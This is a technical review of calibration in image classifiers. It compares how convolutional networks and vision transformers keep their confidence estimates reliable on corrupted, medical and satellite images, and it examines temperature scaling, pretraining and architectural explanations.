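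BEiT and EVA are vision transformers pretrained to predict what hidden image patches contain. BEiT then also trains on ImageNet-21K labels. Each row of the table is a single checkpoint, so the study can't separate what is typical of a family from what is particular to one set of weights.

On clean images, the more accurate networks had higher ECE. ConvNeXt was 86.2% accurate with an ECE of 0.094, and ViT was 81.8% accurate with an ECE of 0.038. The reliability diagrams showed that the three newer networks were underconfident. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and ViT's to 0.021. The remaining difference of 0.005 is too small to rank the two networks, but ConvNeXt's large drop shows that most of its initial error was in its average confidence.

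The researchers then tested the networks on 95 corrupted versions of ImageNet, covering 19 kinds of corruption at five severities. Without recalibration, ECE rose with severity for the traditional networks and fell for the newer ones. The pattern was the same on ImageNetV2, where ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer networks and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the traditional ones.

ImageNet-A is a much harder test. The traditional networks became far worse calibrated on it, while the ECE of the newer ones stayed about the same and ConvNeXt's improved slightly. ResNet-50 is at a disadvantage here because ImageNet-A includes only images that a ResNet-50 misclassified.

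### Temperature scaling under severe shift

Temperature scaling did little to improve the newer networks' calibration under strong corruption and sometimes made it worse. Hekler and colleagues fitted each temperature on 10% of the clean validation images and left the corrupted copies of those images out of the tests. Scaling worked well for these networks at severities 1 and 2, but its benefit shrank quickly at higher severities. It raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at severity 4 and by 0.034 at severity 5. It also raised EVA's ECE on ImageNetV2, a mild shift.

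The mechanism in the constructed example explains this. EVA is underconfident on clean images, so its fitted temperature is below 1 and raises its confidence. Corruption also raises confidence relative to accuracy, and the two effects add up. A traditional network that is overconfident on clean images gets a temperature above 1, which lowers its confidence. Under shift, that correction is too small but in the right direction. Temperature scaling improved the calibration of ResNet and ViT on both ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A, as it had for the ResNet-50 that Ovadia and colleagues tested in 2019.

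ConvNeXt's results are harder to explain. Its reliability diagrams show that it stays underconfident even under severe shift, so raising its confidence should have reduced its ECE. It did on ImageNetV2, but on ImageNet-A recalibration increased its ECE. ConvNeXt may be underconfident at some confidence levels and overconfident at others, which a single temperature can't correct. The temperature may also raise confidence too far, because hard images produce more of the middling confidences that scaling changes most.

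More flexible corrections didn't solve the problem. The researchers also tried isotonic regression and splines, which fit a curve from old to new confidence instead of a single number. Both beat temperature scaling on clean images for every network, but their advantage shrank as the shift became more severe. On ViT at severity 5, temperature scaling beat both. A flexible curve follows the clean images more closely, so its fit probably worsens more when the images change.

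The satellite-image study *Beyond Accuracy* found that scaling had almost no effect. Under heavy simulated cloud, it changed the ECE of a network pretrained on satellite images from 0.400 to 0.403. A correction that is right for clean images is of little use when confidence differs from accuracy by 40 points.

A user could instead choose the temperature on the shifted images, but this requires a method that works without labels. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) proposes one for CLIP and a similar network, SigLIP. The raw similarity scores of CLIP and SigLIP give nearly uniform probabilities and therefore very low confidence. The method picks the temperature that brings these probabilities closest to those of an ordinary classifier on the same unlabelled images. Because the ordinary classifier usually becomes somewhat overconfident under shift,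 the method may pass some of that overconfidence on to CLIP and SigLIP.

### Robustness or a convenient bias

Hekler and colleagues regard the newer networks as more robust under shift and recommend ConvNeXt to users who need reliable confidence estimates. They also say that underconfidence on clean images partly offsets the overconfidence that shift causes. Both explanations may be partly true, but they explain different parts of the results.

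The fall in ECE comes from the networks' initial underconfidence. A network that was simply robust would have a low ECE on clean images and keep it as severity rose. ECE can fall only if there is some error to begin with, and in the study it fell for the networks that started underconfident. The label-smoothing experiment produced the same kind of advantage by changing only the training labels, and temperature scaling removed that advantage.

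Two findings support real robustness. Confidence rose less relative to accuracy in the newer networks than in the traditional ones, which corresponds to a smaller $d$ in the constructed example. The newer networks also had lower ECE under severe shift after recalibration, when differences in starting confidence should matter much less.

Neither finding shows what makes the newer networks robust. These networks are also more accurate, and calibration error generally rises with classification error, so a fair comparison would match the networks on accuracy under shift. All three newer networks were also pretrained on ImageNet-21K before training on ImageNet, compared with only one of the traditional networks. Pinto and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet-21K more than halved the ECE of both ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B on three of the shifted sets. Much of the advantage of the "current-generation"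 networks may therefore come from pretraining.

ConvNeXt and ViT offer the fairest comparison, since both were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, but one pair of checkpoints can't isolate the effect of architecture. Hekler and colleagues acknowledge that the underconfidence could come from architecture, pretraining data or training methods such as augmentation, and that separating these would require large-scale training experiments. When they fine-tuned ConvNeXt and BEiT on medical images, ECE again rose with classification error, so they attributed the robustness on ImageNet to training rather than architecture.

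They also suggest that underconfidence may be an advantage in medicine, where caution is often preferable. But underconfidence can also lead to unnecessary referrals. The hospital in the earlier example refers every scan with a confidence below 0.9, because an error carries a loss of 10 and a referral a loss of 1. If an underconfident network is right on 95% of the scans to which it gives a confidence of 0.85, the hospital refers all of them at a loss of 1 each, while accepting the network's answers would carry an average loss of 0.5.

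### Different results for the same architectures

*Beyond Overconfidence* reports much higher ECEs than Pinto and colleagues, who measured 2.9% for ConvNeXt-B and 1.4% for ViT-B/16 on networks of the same name. Both studies used timm checkpoints pretrained on ImageNet-21K. Vishniakov and colleagues also measured a low ECE for ConvNeXt-B, 2.5%.

Differences in binning can't explain a gap this large, because ECE is at least as large as the difference between average confidence and accuracy, whatever the bins. The ConvNeXt-B that Pinto and colleagues tested therefore had an average confidence within three points of its accuracy. The one in *Beyond Overconfidence* was probably about nine points underconfident, since a single temperature removed most of its calibration error. *Beyond Overconfidence* describes its bins as equal in size in one place and equally spaced in another, but it reports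 the same pattern with 15, 25 and 50 bins.

The two studies' results most likely differ because they used different weights. Their accuracies also differ, by 0.7 points for ConvNeXt-B and 3.8 points for ViT-B/16, and timm offers networks of the same architecture trained with different recipes. Preprocessing can also change both accuracy and confidence, but Pinto and colleagues tried two sets of preprocessing settings and found that the results for ConvNeXt and ViT hardly changed.

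*Data for "Beyond Overconfidence"* (2025) contains the logits and labels for ImageNet, ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A in files named after the timm checkpoints, so readers can identify the weights, refit the temperatures and compute ECE with other bins. The ImageNet-C outputs were too large to include and are available only on request, so the results by severity are harder to verify.

If the weights differ, "ConvNeXt is underconfident" describes one checkpoint, not the architecture. The same caution applies to transformers, since Hekler and colleagues group ViT-B/16 with the traditional networks, which they describe as overconfident, while Kim and colleagues found it underconfident.

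Kim and colleagues attribute underconfidence to attention. They argue that attention makes a network's internal representation of an image change along a curve as the image changes steadily. This can't be the whole explanation, because ConvNeXt and EfficientNet-NoisyStudent have been underconfident without attention between patches. The label-smoothing experiment showed that a training recipe can produce underconfidence in a convolutional network. Researchers could test whether attention adds to it by training a transformer and a convolutional network with the same labels, augmentation and pretraining, and comparing their signed ECEs at each corruption severity.

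## Tests on medical and satellite images

The 2021 survey by Minderer and colleagues tested every model on ImageNet's classes. Developers of medical and satellite classifiers often start from the same networks but fine-tune them on a different kind of image, usually with far fewer examples and only a few classes. In most of the comparisons below, vision transformers do not stay better calibrated than convolutional networks after this fine-tuning, which suggests that architecture does not largely determine calibration. Which family is better calibrated depends on the task, the type of corruption and the pretraining.

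### Four medical datasets

*Beyond Overconfidence*, which found newer networks underconfident on clean ImageNet images, also covers four medical tasks.

| Images | Number | Classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breast ultrasound | 780 | 2 (benign or malignant) |
| Skin lesions | 10,015 | 7 |
| Retinal scans | 109,309 | 4 |
| Chest X-rays of children | 5,586 | 2 (pneumonia or not) |

On each dataset, Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, and two transformers, ViT and BEiT. They replaced the output layer and trained only that layer for several epochs, so that the random new weights couldn't disturb the pretrained ones. They then trained the whole network, with smaller learning rates in the early layers. They chose the settings with the best cross-validation accuracy on the training images.

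Using one fine-tuning procedure for all four networks removes a difference that confounds most ImageNet comparisons, but the starting weights still differed. In the paper's ImageNet tests, the ResNet had been trained on ImageNet alone, while the other three had also been trained on ImageNet-21K.

ResNet and ConvNeXt were more accurate and better calibrated than ViT and BEiT on all four datasets. The ResNet was a strong baseline, more accurate than the published ResNet-50 benchmark on every dataset. If it started from the same weights as in the ImageNet tests, it had the least pretraining, so the amount of pretraining can't explain its lead over the two transformers.

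Hekler and colleagues plot the medical ECEs without giving the values, so it is hard to judge the size of the convolutional networks' lead in calibration. Readers could compute it from the networks' outputs, which have been released. Part of the lead may come from the convolutional networks' higher accuracy. The plots include only one network per architecture, so they can't show whether a ViT of the same accuracy would be as well calibrated.

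The breast result is the weakest of the four. If a fifth of the 780 images (156) form the test set, each of the paper's 15 bins holds about ten images, and even a perfectly calibrated network with 90% accuracy would have an ECE of about 0.07. *Independent evaluation of machine learning and deep learning models for breast cancer* describes the same difficulty with the same ultrasound images. All five of its convolutional networks had a higher ECE on these images than on two collections of tissue images, which is consistent with the small number of images per bin.

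Hekler and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks did better because they extract patterns at several scales, their edge and texture detectors carry over well from ImageNet, and their bias towards local patterns suits scans taken under standard protocols. They also suggest that cutting an image into patches may transfer poorly to medical images. They did not test these explanations. Minderer and colleagues had speculated that the same bias might explain why convolutional networks were worse calibrated on ImageNet. If both are right, the effect of the bias depends on the images.

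The convolutional networks also led on the retinal scans, which are 140 times as numerous as the breast images. Scarce training images therefore can't be the only reason for their lead, though a built-in bias should help most when images are scarce.

### Corrupted skin images

Hekler and colleagues tested distribution shift on one of the four datasets, the skin lesion images. They applied 15 corruptions at five severities. Some were general, such as noise and blur, and others were specific to skin photography, such as black corners and characters printed on the image.

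Under corruption, BEiT had the smallest loss of accuracy and the smallest rise in ECE, but ConvNeXt had the highest accuracy and the lowest ECE. A doctor who reads the confidence scores cares more about the ECE itself than about how much it has risen, which favours ConvNeXt.

ConvNeXt also did much better than ResNet, and Hekler and colleagues credit its modern design. But more pretraining could also explain the difference, because the ConvNeXt in their ImageNet tests was pretrained more than the ResNet.

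On ImageNet-C, the ECE of ConvNeXt and BEiT fell as corruption became more severe, but on the skin images, ECE rose with classification error for every network. Hekler and colleagues infer that the robustness on ImageNet came from training, particularly pretraining on large amounts of similar data, and was not inherent in the architectures.

The first half of this inference is sound. The same two architectures behaved in opposite ways on the two datasets, so architecture alone can't have produced the falling ECE. The experiment doesn't establish the second half. The networks had the same ImageNet pretraining in both tests, so the amount of pretraining didn't change. The pretraining images were not equally similar to the two sets of test images, but the tests also differed in the number of classes, the size of the fine-tuning set, the fine-tuning recipe and some of the corruptions.

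The fine-tuning recipe is a simpler possible explanation. On ImageNet, the ECE of these networks could fall because they started out underconfident. If fine-tuning on skin images removed that underconfidence, ECE would rise with severity even if accuracy and confidence responded to corruption as before. Comparing average confidence with accuracy in the released outputs for the clean skin images would test this.

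### Other medical comparisons

In two smaller comparisons, a convolutional network also did better than a standard ViT. *Sparse-Observation Multi-Horizon Glaucoma Progression Forecasting with Biologically Constrained Temporal Consistency* covers networks that forecast the course of glaucoma, an eye disease. *An early evaluation of MedSigLIP in thyroid cytology* covers networks that classify images of thyroid cells. The thyroid researchers left the pretrained networks' weights unchanged and trained only a classifier on top. MedSigLIP is a version of SigLIP pretrained on medical data.

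| Network | Type | ECE, glaucoma | ECE, thyroid cells |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ConvNeXt | convolutional | 0.050 | – |
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | – | 0.044 |
| MobileNet | convolutional | 0.153 | – |
| EfficientNet | convolutional | 0.304 | 0.052 |
| ViT | transformer | 0.073 | 0.082 |
| MedSigLIP | transformer | – | 0.025 |

Calibration varies among the convolutional networks. On glaucoma, the ViT is slightly worse calibrated than ConvNeXt but far better calibrated than MobileNet and EfficientNet. EfficientNet's ECE is six times as high on glaucoma as on thyroid cells, where it is lower than the ViT's.

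MedSigLIP's image encoder and the ViT are both vision transformers, but on thyroid cells MedSigLIP has the lowest ECE and the ViT has the highest. The thyroid researchers suggest that medical pretraining may make confidence more reliable even when accuracy is similar. This explanation is plausible and fits the idea that pretraining on similar images helps, but it is based on a single comparison, and the two transformers also differ in size and training method.

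Transformers can also be more confident than other networks when they fail. *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma* compared three networks that outline tumours in liver scans, testing them on two outside collections. The networks were a convolutional model, a transformer called SwinUNETR, and a state-space model, which processes an image as a sequence and carries a running summary along it. In scans where the networks failed completely, the convolutional and state-space models had an average confidence of 0.41 to 0.46, compared with about 0.98 for SwinUNETR.

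Those scans are a selected group, so the figures don't measure calibration over the whole test set. The convolutional and state-space models were also miscalibrated, overconfident on one collection and underconfident on the other. But a hospital that sends low-confidence scans to a doctor would catch many of these two models' failures and almost none of the transformer's. ViT's ImageNet results under corruption don't indicate this problem.

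### Satellite images

The satellite-image study *Beyond Accuracy*, from August 2026, compares 16 encoders, the parts of a network that turn an image into features. Eight were pretrained on satellite or aerial images, seven on ordinary images, and one was an untrained baseline with random filters. The researchers froze each encoder and trained a linear probe on its features for four land-use and scene classification datasets.

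They then corrupted the test images with simulated clouds and their shadows, noise from a failing sensor, or motion blur from a moving satellite, each at five severities. The table gives the ECE at severity 3, averaged over the four datasets.

| Encoder | Pretraining images | Clean accuracy | Clean ECE | Cloud | Noise | Blur |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B/16 | ordinary | 83.5% | 0.024 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.06 |
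| ViT-L/16 | ordinary | 87.0% | 0.020 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Swin-Tiny | ordinary | 83.5% | 0.064 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ordinary | 85.4% | 0.048 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| ResNet-50 | ordinary | 82.9% | 0.030 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Panopticon | satellite | 88.1% | 0.023 | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| DINOv3-Sat (ViT-L) | satellite | 87.7% | 0.025 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| Clay | satellite | 84.9% | 0.025 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
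| Average of 7 | ordinary | 83.9% | 0.038 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| Average of 8 | satellite | 84.7% | 0.034 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.17 |

ViT-L/16 has a lower ECE than ConvNeXt-L at every severity of cloud and blur, but a higher ECE at every severity of noise. The ViTs were pretrained on labelled images, while ConvNeXt-L was pretrained without labels using DINOv3, in which a network learns to match the outputs of a slowly changing copy of itself.

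These ECEs are far larger than those on ImageNet-C because accuracy drops sharply while confidence falls much less. The 16 encoders' mean accuracy falls from 84% on clean images to 34% under cloud and 15% under noise at severity 3. An encoder that keeps more of its accuracy will therefore tend to have a lower ECE, and the researchers don't compare encoders at equal accuracy.

Swin-Tiny has the highest ECE of the 16 networks on clean images and the lowest under cloud from severity 2 onwards. Temperature scaling slightly lowered its ECE under light cloud but raised it by 0.07 at severity 3, as expected for a network that starts out underconfident. Its ECE after scaling, about 0.16, is still lower than ViT-L/16's, so underconfidence probably explains only part of its advantage under cloud.

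An encoder's calibration on clean images poorly predicted its calibration under shift. The researchers ranked the encoders on clean and shifted images and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Between clean images and images with cloud at severity 3, τ was 0.39 for accuracy but 0.07 for ECE. These values are imprecise because they come from 16 encoders, but τ declined with severity under all three corruptions. In the 2021 survey, by contrast, models that were Pareto-optimal on clean ImageNet remained so on new photographs and renditions.

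Size has no consistent effect either. ViT-L/16 is better calibrated than the smaller ViT-B/16 in almost every condition, but it is also more accurate on clean images. Among the satellite encoders, OLMo-Base is more accurate on clean images than the smaller OLMo-Tiny, but its ECE at severity 3 is higher under all three corruptions (0.44 compared with 0.34 under cloud).

Pretraining made a larger and more consistent difference. The group pretrained on satellite images had the higher average ECE in all 15 combinations of corruption and severity. This is some evidence against the idea that pretraining on similar images produces robust calibration, since that group's pretraining data included far more images like the test images.

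The comparison in the table that comes closest to being controlled is between ViT-L/16 and DINOv3-Sat, two large vision transformers with nearly the same accuracy and ECE on clean images. DINOv3-Sat's ECE is five times that of ViT-L/16 under blur and 0.28 higher under noise. Under every corruption, the ECE gap between these two models is larger than the gap between ViT-L/16 and ConvNeXt-L. The two transformers were trained with different methods as well as different images, so the images may not explain the gap.

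The researchers measured how rigid each encoder's features were, using a score that equals 1 when corruption leaves the arrangement of the images in feature space unchanged. The score averaged about 0.82 for the satellite encoders and 0.61 for the others. The researchers hypothesize that when corruption barely changes the features, the probe's confidence stays high while its accuracy falls. Their evidence is a correlation across encoders. Rigidity alone isn't sufficient to cause these confident errors, since Panopticon scored 0.79 and made the fewest of them.

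All these results come from frozen encoders. Hekler and colleagues trained every layer on their medical images, which might remove some of the rigidity. This may partly explain why the two studies' results differ for similar pretraining.

### Size and pretraining in larger comparisons

Roschewitz and colleagues studied real shifts rather than simulated ones. They averaged their results over architectures, so they do not rank the families. Under shift, networks fine-tuned from foundation models were clearly better calibrated than networks trained from scratch, even when the latter were recalibrated with a method designed for shifted images.

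That comparison varies both pretraining and architecture. Five of the six designs trained from scratch were convolutional (two ResNets, EfficientNet, MobileNet and a small ConvNeXt), while the foundation models were mostly vision transformers, so architecture might explain some of the foundation models' advantage. In a separate test, ViT-B was better calibrated with pretraining than without it, which shows that pretraining accounts for at least some of the difference.

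*An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration* (2023) reports results for 100 pretrained networks fine-tuned on datasets with several image styles or sources. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same classes, networks with more parameters and networks pretrained on more images tended to have a lower ECE on the style left out of fine-tuning.

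If extra pretraining helps mainly on unfamiliar images, this result is compatible with the 2021 BiT experiments, where no such trend appeared on clean ImageNet. But on PACS, larger networks and more pretraining data also went with fewer errors, so the lower ECE may simply accompany higher accuracy. Larger networks also tend to have more pretraining data, so the two trends are hard to separate.

In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks from nine architectures and tested them on 172 pairs of training and shifted datasets. Their measures included calibration error. Networks that were more accurate on familiar images tended to be more accurate on shifted ones, but this relation depended largely on the dataset, so a trend on one dataset may not hold on another.

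## Experiments on why architecture might affect calibration

Minderer and colleagues speculated that ViT and MLP-Mixer stayed well calibrated because they assume little about the layout of an image, but they did not test this experimentally. In their conclusion, they suggested that "non-convolutional architectures more broadly" have calibration benefits under certain kinds of distribution shift, and they called for further work on inductive bias.

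Another possible explanation is self-attention. Pinto and colleagues criticize researchers' tendency to credit it whenever transformers beat convolutional networks. MLP-Mixer has no attention, yet it was about as well calibrated as ViT in the 2021 survey. So attention isn't necessary for good calibration, though it could still be one way to achieve it.

Weak spatial bias fits the results for ViT and MLP-Mixer but not those for newer networks such as Swin and ConvNeXt. Swin's small attention windows and ConvNeXt's convolutions both build in the assumption that nearby pixels belong together. Yet in tests by Pinto and colleagues, these networks were about as well calibrated as ViT under shift.

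### What the networks rely on

A transformer can compare distant parts of an image from the first layer, so it might learn to use the whole image where a convolutional network relies on a simple local cue. Pinto and colleagues tested this by joining a handwritten digit from MNIST and a photograph from CIFAR-10 into one image. A 0 always came with a car and a 1 always with a truck, so a network could tell the two classes apart from either half.

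They fine-tuned each network on these pairs for three epochs, then replaced one half at random. If accuracy falls to about 50%, which is chance with two classes, the network was relying on the half that changed.

Two further tests used ImageNet classes. In the background test, the researchers compared accuracy on objects pasted onto backgrounds from the same class and from a random class. A larger gap means more reliance on backgrounds. In the texture test, each image had the shape of one class and the texture of another, and higher accuracy means less reliance on texture. The table gives percentages.

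| Networks | Accuracy, random digit | Accuracy, random photograph | Background gap | Accuracy, conflicting texture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BiT (6) | 48.1–48.5 | 99.9–100 | 4.5–7.0 | 31.1–37.2 |
| ConvNeXt (3) | 48.2–48.8 | 99.7–99.9 | 2.9–3.6 | 30.6–37.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 48.6 | 99.8 | 4.3 | 30.8 |
| ViT-L/16 | 52.8 | 95.7 | 4.0 | 47.2 |
| Swin (2) | 48.7–48.8 | 99.6–99.7 | 4.5 | 27.0–30.1 |

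Both transformers and convolutional networks used the digit and largely ignored the photograph. ViT-L/16 made slight use of the photograph and was by far the best at ignoring texture, but ViT-B/16, which has the same design, showed neither advantage. ConvNeXt relied least on backgrounds. Attention alone evidently doesn't stop a network from taking shortcuts.

All three tests measure accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence about calibration. A network that recognises otters by the water around them will misclassify an otter on a road, but it is miscalibrated only if it stays confident. Swin, for example, relied on texture more than most of the other networks, yet its ECE on drawings and other renditions was among the lowest.

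### Curved representations

Kim and colleagues looked for a cause inside the network, starting from the puzzle that transformers were underconfident on ImageNet but hard to fool with small, deliberately chosen changes to the image. Low confidence usually means that an image lies close to a decision boundary, the border between two predicted classes, so a small change to the image should be enough to change the prediction.

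They changed an image in 50 equal steps along one direction. Each step raised or lowered every pixel value by the same small amount, whichever increased the loss. They recorded the network's output just before its final layer and measured the angle between successive movements of that output. In ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2 the output moved in an almost straight line, but in ViT-B/16 and Swin-T it turned sharply during the early steps and then straightened.

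Kim and colleagues trace part of this to the arithmetic of attention. Convolution is linear, so the response to an image $X$ plus a change $P$ is the sum of the separate responses. Attention scores come from multiplying the input by itself. With $W$ for the product of the learned weight matrices,

$$(X+P)\,W\,(X+P)^\top = XWX^\top + PWP^\top + XWP^\top + PWX^\top.$$

The last two terms depend on the image and the change together, so equal steps in the input don't produce equal steps in the scores. The softmax then adds more nonlinearity.

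The researchers argue that confidence is low because the boundary is close to the image, but that the output follows a curve and misses the boundary. They tested this by first adding a little random noise, which moved the image out of the curved region. A much smaller deliberate change was then enough to cause a mistake. This is good evidence that the boundary is nearby, but it doesn't show that curvature causes underconfidence, because they didn't vary the curvature and measure the effect on confidence.

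They also measured how much each kind of layer adds to the first angle. The table gives the average contribution per layer in degrees. An activation function is a simple nonlinear function applied between layers, and GELU is a smoother version of the older ReLU.

| Network | Activation | Normalisation | Attention | Convolution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 19° (ReLU) | 0° | – | 0° |
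| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 42° (GELU) | 20° | – | 0° |
| Swin-T | 43° (GELU) | 23° | 40° | 0° |
| DeiT-Ti | 46° (GELU) | 22° | 44° | 0° |
| DeiT-Ti, distilled | 41° (GELU) | 19° | 38° | 0° |

GELU curves the output as much as attention does. ConvNeXt-Tiny, which has GELU but no attention, had a curved output and was underconfident, like the transformers. Kim and colleagues conclude that curvature depends on particular components, not simply on whether a network is a transformer or convolutional.

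Training matters too. The ordinary version of DeiT-Ti, a small transformer, was underconfident. The distilled version, which learned from a convolutional teacher, has essentially the same layers but was less curved and overconfident. *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* gives similar evidence about geometry, though it may measure curvature differently. A ViT-B/16 trained with the self-supervised method DINO had straighter representations than one with standard training, and both models' representations were more curved than the raw pixels.

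Kim and colleagues didn't test the training recipe as an alternative to their explanation. They used released weights for their main comparisons and left the effects of recipes and datasets to future work. Most of the weights came from PyTorch, whose recipe for vision transformers softens the training labels, so the recipe alone might produce underconfidence. They also measured calibration only on clean ImageNet images, so their results can't explain why the gap between ViT and BiT grows under corruption.

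### Fixing the recipe and changing the architecture

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, trained DeiT-S, a transformer with about 22 million parameters, and ResNet-50, which has about 25 million, on ImageNet without extra data. After 100 epochs, the two had almost equal accuracy on clean images (76.8% and 76.9%). On ImageNet-C, DeiT-S had a corruption error of 48.0 and ResNet-50 had 57.9. This score is the average error as a percentage of AlexNet's, so lower is better.

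The researchers then trained ResNet-50 with the transformer's optimiser, learning-rate schedule and augmentation, which cut its corruption error only to 55.6. The best training recipe they found for it reached 52.3. Training ResNet-50 to imitate DeiT-S didn't close the gap either, as its error was still 54.2. They attribute the remaining difference to the transformer's architecture.

Pinto and colleagues criticised this shortened schedule for weakening the transformer. Bai and colleagues also trained for the usual 300 epochs, comparing DeiT-S with the larger ResNet-101 to keep clean accuracy close (79.9% and 80.2%). DeiT-S still had the lower corruption error, 42.8 against 45.8, but its lead was much smaller than in the first comparison.

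*Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2022) examines which parts of a transformer matter. They trained every network with the 300-epoch DeiT recipe and altered ResNets one component at a time, keeping computation similar to that of DeiT-S. The modified ResNet in the table uses depth-wise convolution, in which each filter processes a single feature channel.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Corruption error, ImageNet-C | Accuracy, ImageNet-R | Accuracy, ImageNet-Sketch |
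| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 78.4% | 51.2 | 39.2% | 27.7% |
| DeiT-S | 79.8% | 42.8 | 41.9% | 29.1% |
| Modified ResNet | 79.7% | 50.1 | 41.3% | 29.1% |
| Modified ResNet, 4-pixel patches | 79.6% | 51.2 | 40.5% | 28.3% |
| Modified ResNet, 16-pixel patches | 78.5% | 44.3 | 44.8% | 32.0% |

Cutting the image into 16-pixel patches, as a ViT does, removed most of the gap between the convolutional network and the transformer on ImageNet-C. It also put the convolutional network ahead on drawings and other renditions, but lowered accuracy on clean images by about one point. Patches of 4 pixels didn't help. Larger filters also helped, though the gains levelled off as the filters approached 13×13. With patches, larger filters and fewer activation and normalisation layers, the best convolutional network reached a corruption error of 42.3, slightly better than DeiT-S.

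This undercuts the claim that robustness needs attention, and partly supports the idea that weaker spatial bias helps. A 13×13 filter is still applied in the same way across the whole image, but it is less restricted to immediate neighbours than a 3×3 filter. The large patches used in both ViT and MLP-Mixer could also explain some of the 2021 results.

Convolutional networks can even outperform transformers when their designs are similar. Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing*, compared five pairs of ConvNeXt and Swin networks of nearly equal size and ImageNet accuracy. They rendered 272,000 images of everyday objects, varying one property at a time, such as the object's angle or size. ConvNeXt was more accurate in every pair. ConvNeXt-S classified 27.7% of the images correctly and Swin-S 22.1%,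 although Swin-S was slightly better on ImageNet. ConvNeXt was also more stable when the pose or scale changed, but Swin was more stable when another object hid much of the target.

Bai et al., Wang et al. and Ruiz et al. measured accuracy or the stability of predictions, not calibration. More accurate models usually have a lower ECE, but these results can't show whether one architecture is better calibrated than another at equal accuracy.

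### Calibration across thousands of convolutional networks

Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, could directly test whether accuracy on corrupted images can stand in for calibration. They measured accuracy and ECE on networks from NATS-Bench, a collection other researchers had built for architecture search, the automated design of networks. It has two parts, each with its own fixed training recipe. In one, 6,466 networks differ in how their layers connect. In the other, 32,768 networks have the same connections but different numbers of filters. They report 117,702 "unique" networks because they count each design three times, once for each dataset.

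Tao and colleagues used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120, which contains images from 120 ImageNet classes shrunk to 16×16 pixels. Among the 1,000 most accurate networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy on corrupted images correlated strongly with ECE. Among the 4,000 most accurate, the correlation disappeared for most measures of robustness. Accuracy under corruption is therefore a reasonable clue to calibration only among networks that are already accurate, and even for those, the study measured ECE on clean images.

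A network's calibration also depended on the dataset. Networks that ranked well by ECE on CIFAR-10 did not tend to rank well on ImageNet16-120, and among the 1,000 most accurate networks the two rankings were negatively correlated. Some of the disagreement may be noise, since ImageNet16-120 has only 3,000 test images. For eleven transformers, calibration on ImageNet16-120 also agreed little with calibration on the CIFAR datasets. If the best-calibrated design changes with the dataset, it is harder to argue that one architecture has a built-in advantage.

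Temperature scaling also changed the networks' ranking by ECE. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between ECE before and after scaling was close to zero. Comparisons of architectures that report only unscaled ECE, such as those by Pinto and colleagues, could therefore give different results after scaling.

Adding filters raised ECE on ImageNet16-120 from about 3% in the narrowest networks to 8% in the widest, but had only a modest effect on CIFAR-10. This five-point change, within one convolutional design and one training recipe, is larger than many of the gaps between convolutional networks and transformers.

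Tao and colleagues also looked for features shared by the 20 best networks on CIFAR-10. All 20 had a shortcut in the same place, and most used convolution in three other places. But the researchers picked these networks by a score that combines accuracy with ECE, so the shared features may reflect high accuracy rather than good calibration.

In this study, the convolutional networks were trained from scratch, while the transformers started from ImageNet weights and were trained for another 60 epochs. The study therefore doesn't compare convolution with attention under the same training recipe.

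### An experiment that would isolate architecture

Researchers could test the effect of architecture directly by training a ResNet, a ConvNeXt, a Swin, a ViT and an MLP-Mixer on the same images with the same recipe. They would need to train each at several sizes, so that the families overlap in accuracy, and with several random seeds, to show how much ECE varies by chance. They would then measure ECE on ImageNet-C and on natural shifts, before and after temperature scaling, and compare networks with equal accuracy on the shifted images.

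The experiment would need more than one training recipe, because a recipe can suit one architecture better than another. When Bai and colleagues switched ResNet-50 to AdamW, the optimiser used for the transformer, its clean accuracy fell from 77.4% to 76.4% and its corruption error rose from 56.9 to 59.3. Training every architecture both with and without softened labels would show whether a difference between architectures persists when the recipe changes. The difference should persist if architecture is the cause, but the split among released ViTs trained with different recipes is a reason to doubt that it will.

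Each explanation predicts that different models will be best calibrated. If attention improves calibration, ViT and Swin should be best. If weak spatial bias improves it, ViT and MLP-Mixer should be best, and the ECE of a convolutional network should fall as its filters grow from 3×3 to 13×13. If large patches improve it, a ResNet with 16-pixel patches should be about as well calibrated as ViT.

None of these studies meets all the conditions. Bai et al. and Wang et al. used a fixed training recipe but didn't measure calibration, and they reported one figure per network with no spread across training runs. Tao et al. measured ECE under a fixed recipe, but only for convolutional networks on clean images.

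Hekler and colleagues' skin-image test comes closest, since they fine-tuned every network with the same procedure and measured ECE under corruption. But they included only one network of each design, and the networks differed in accuracy and probably in pretraining.

A first experiment needs no training, because Bai and colleagues have released their models, including a DeiT-S and a ResNet-50 with nearly equal clean accuracy. Measuring ECE for both on ImageNet-C, after temperature scaling on clean images, would show whether the transformer, which is more accurate on corrupted images, is also better calibrated on them.
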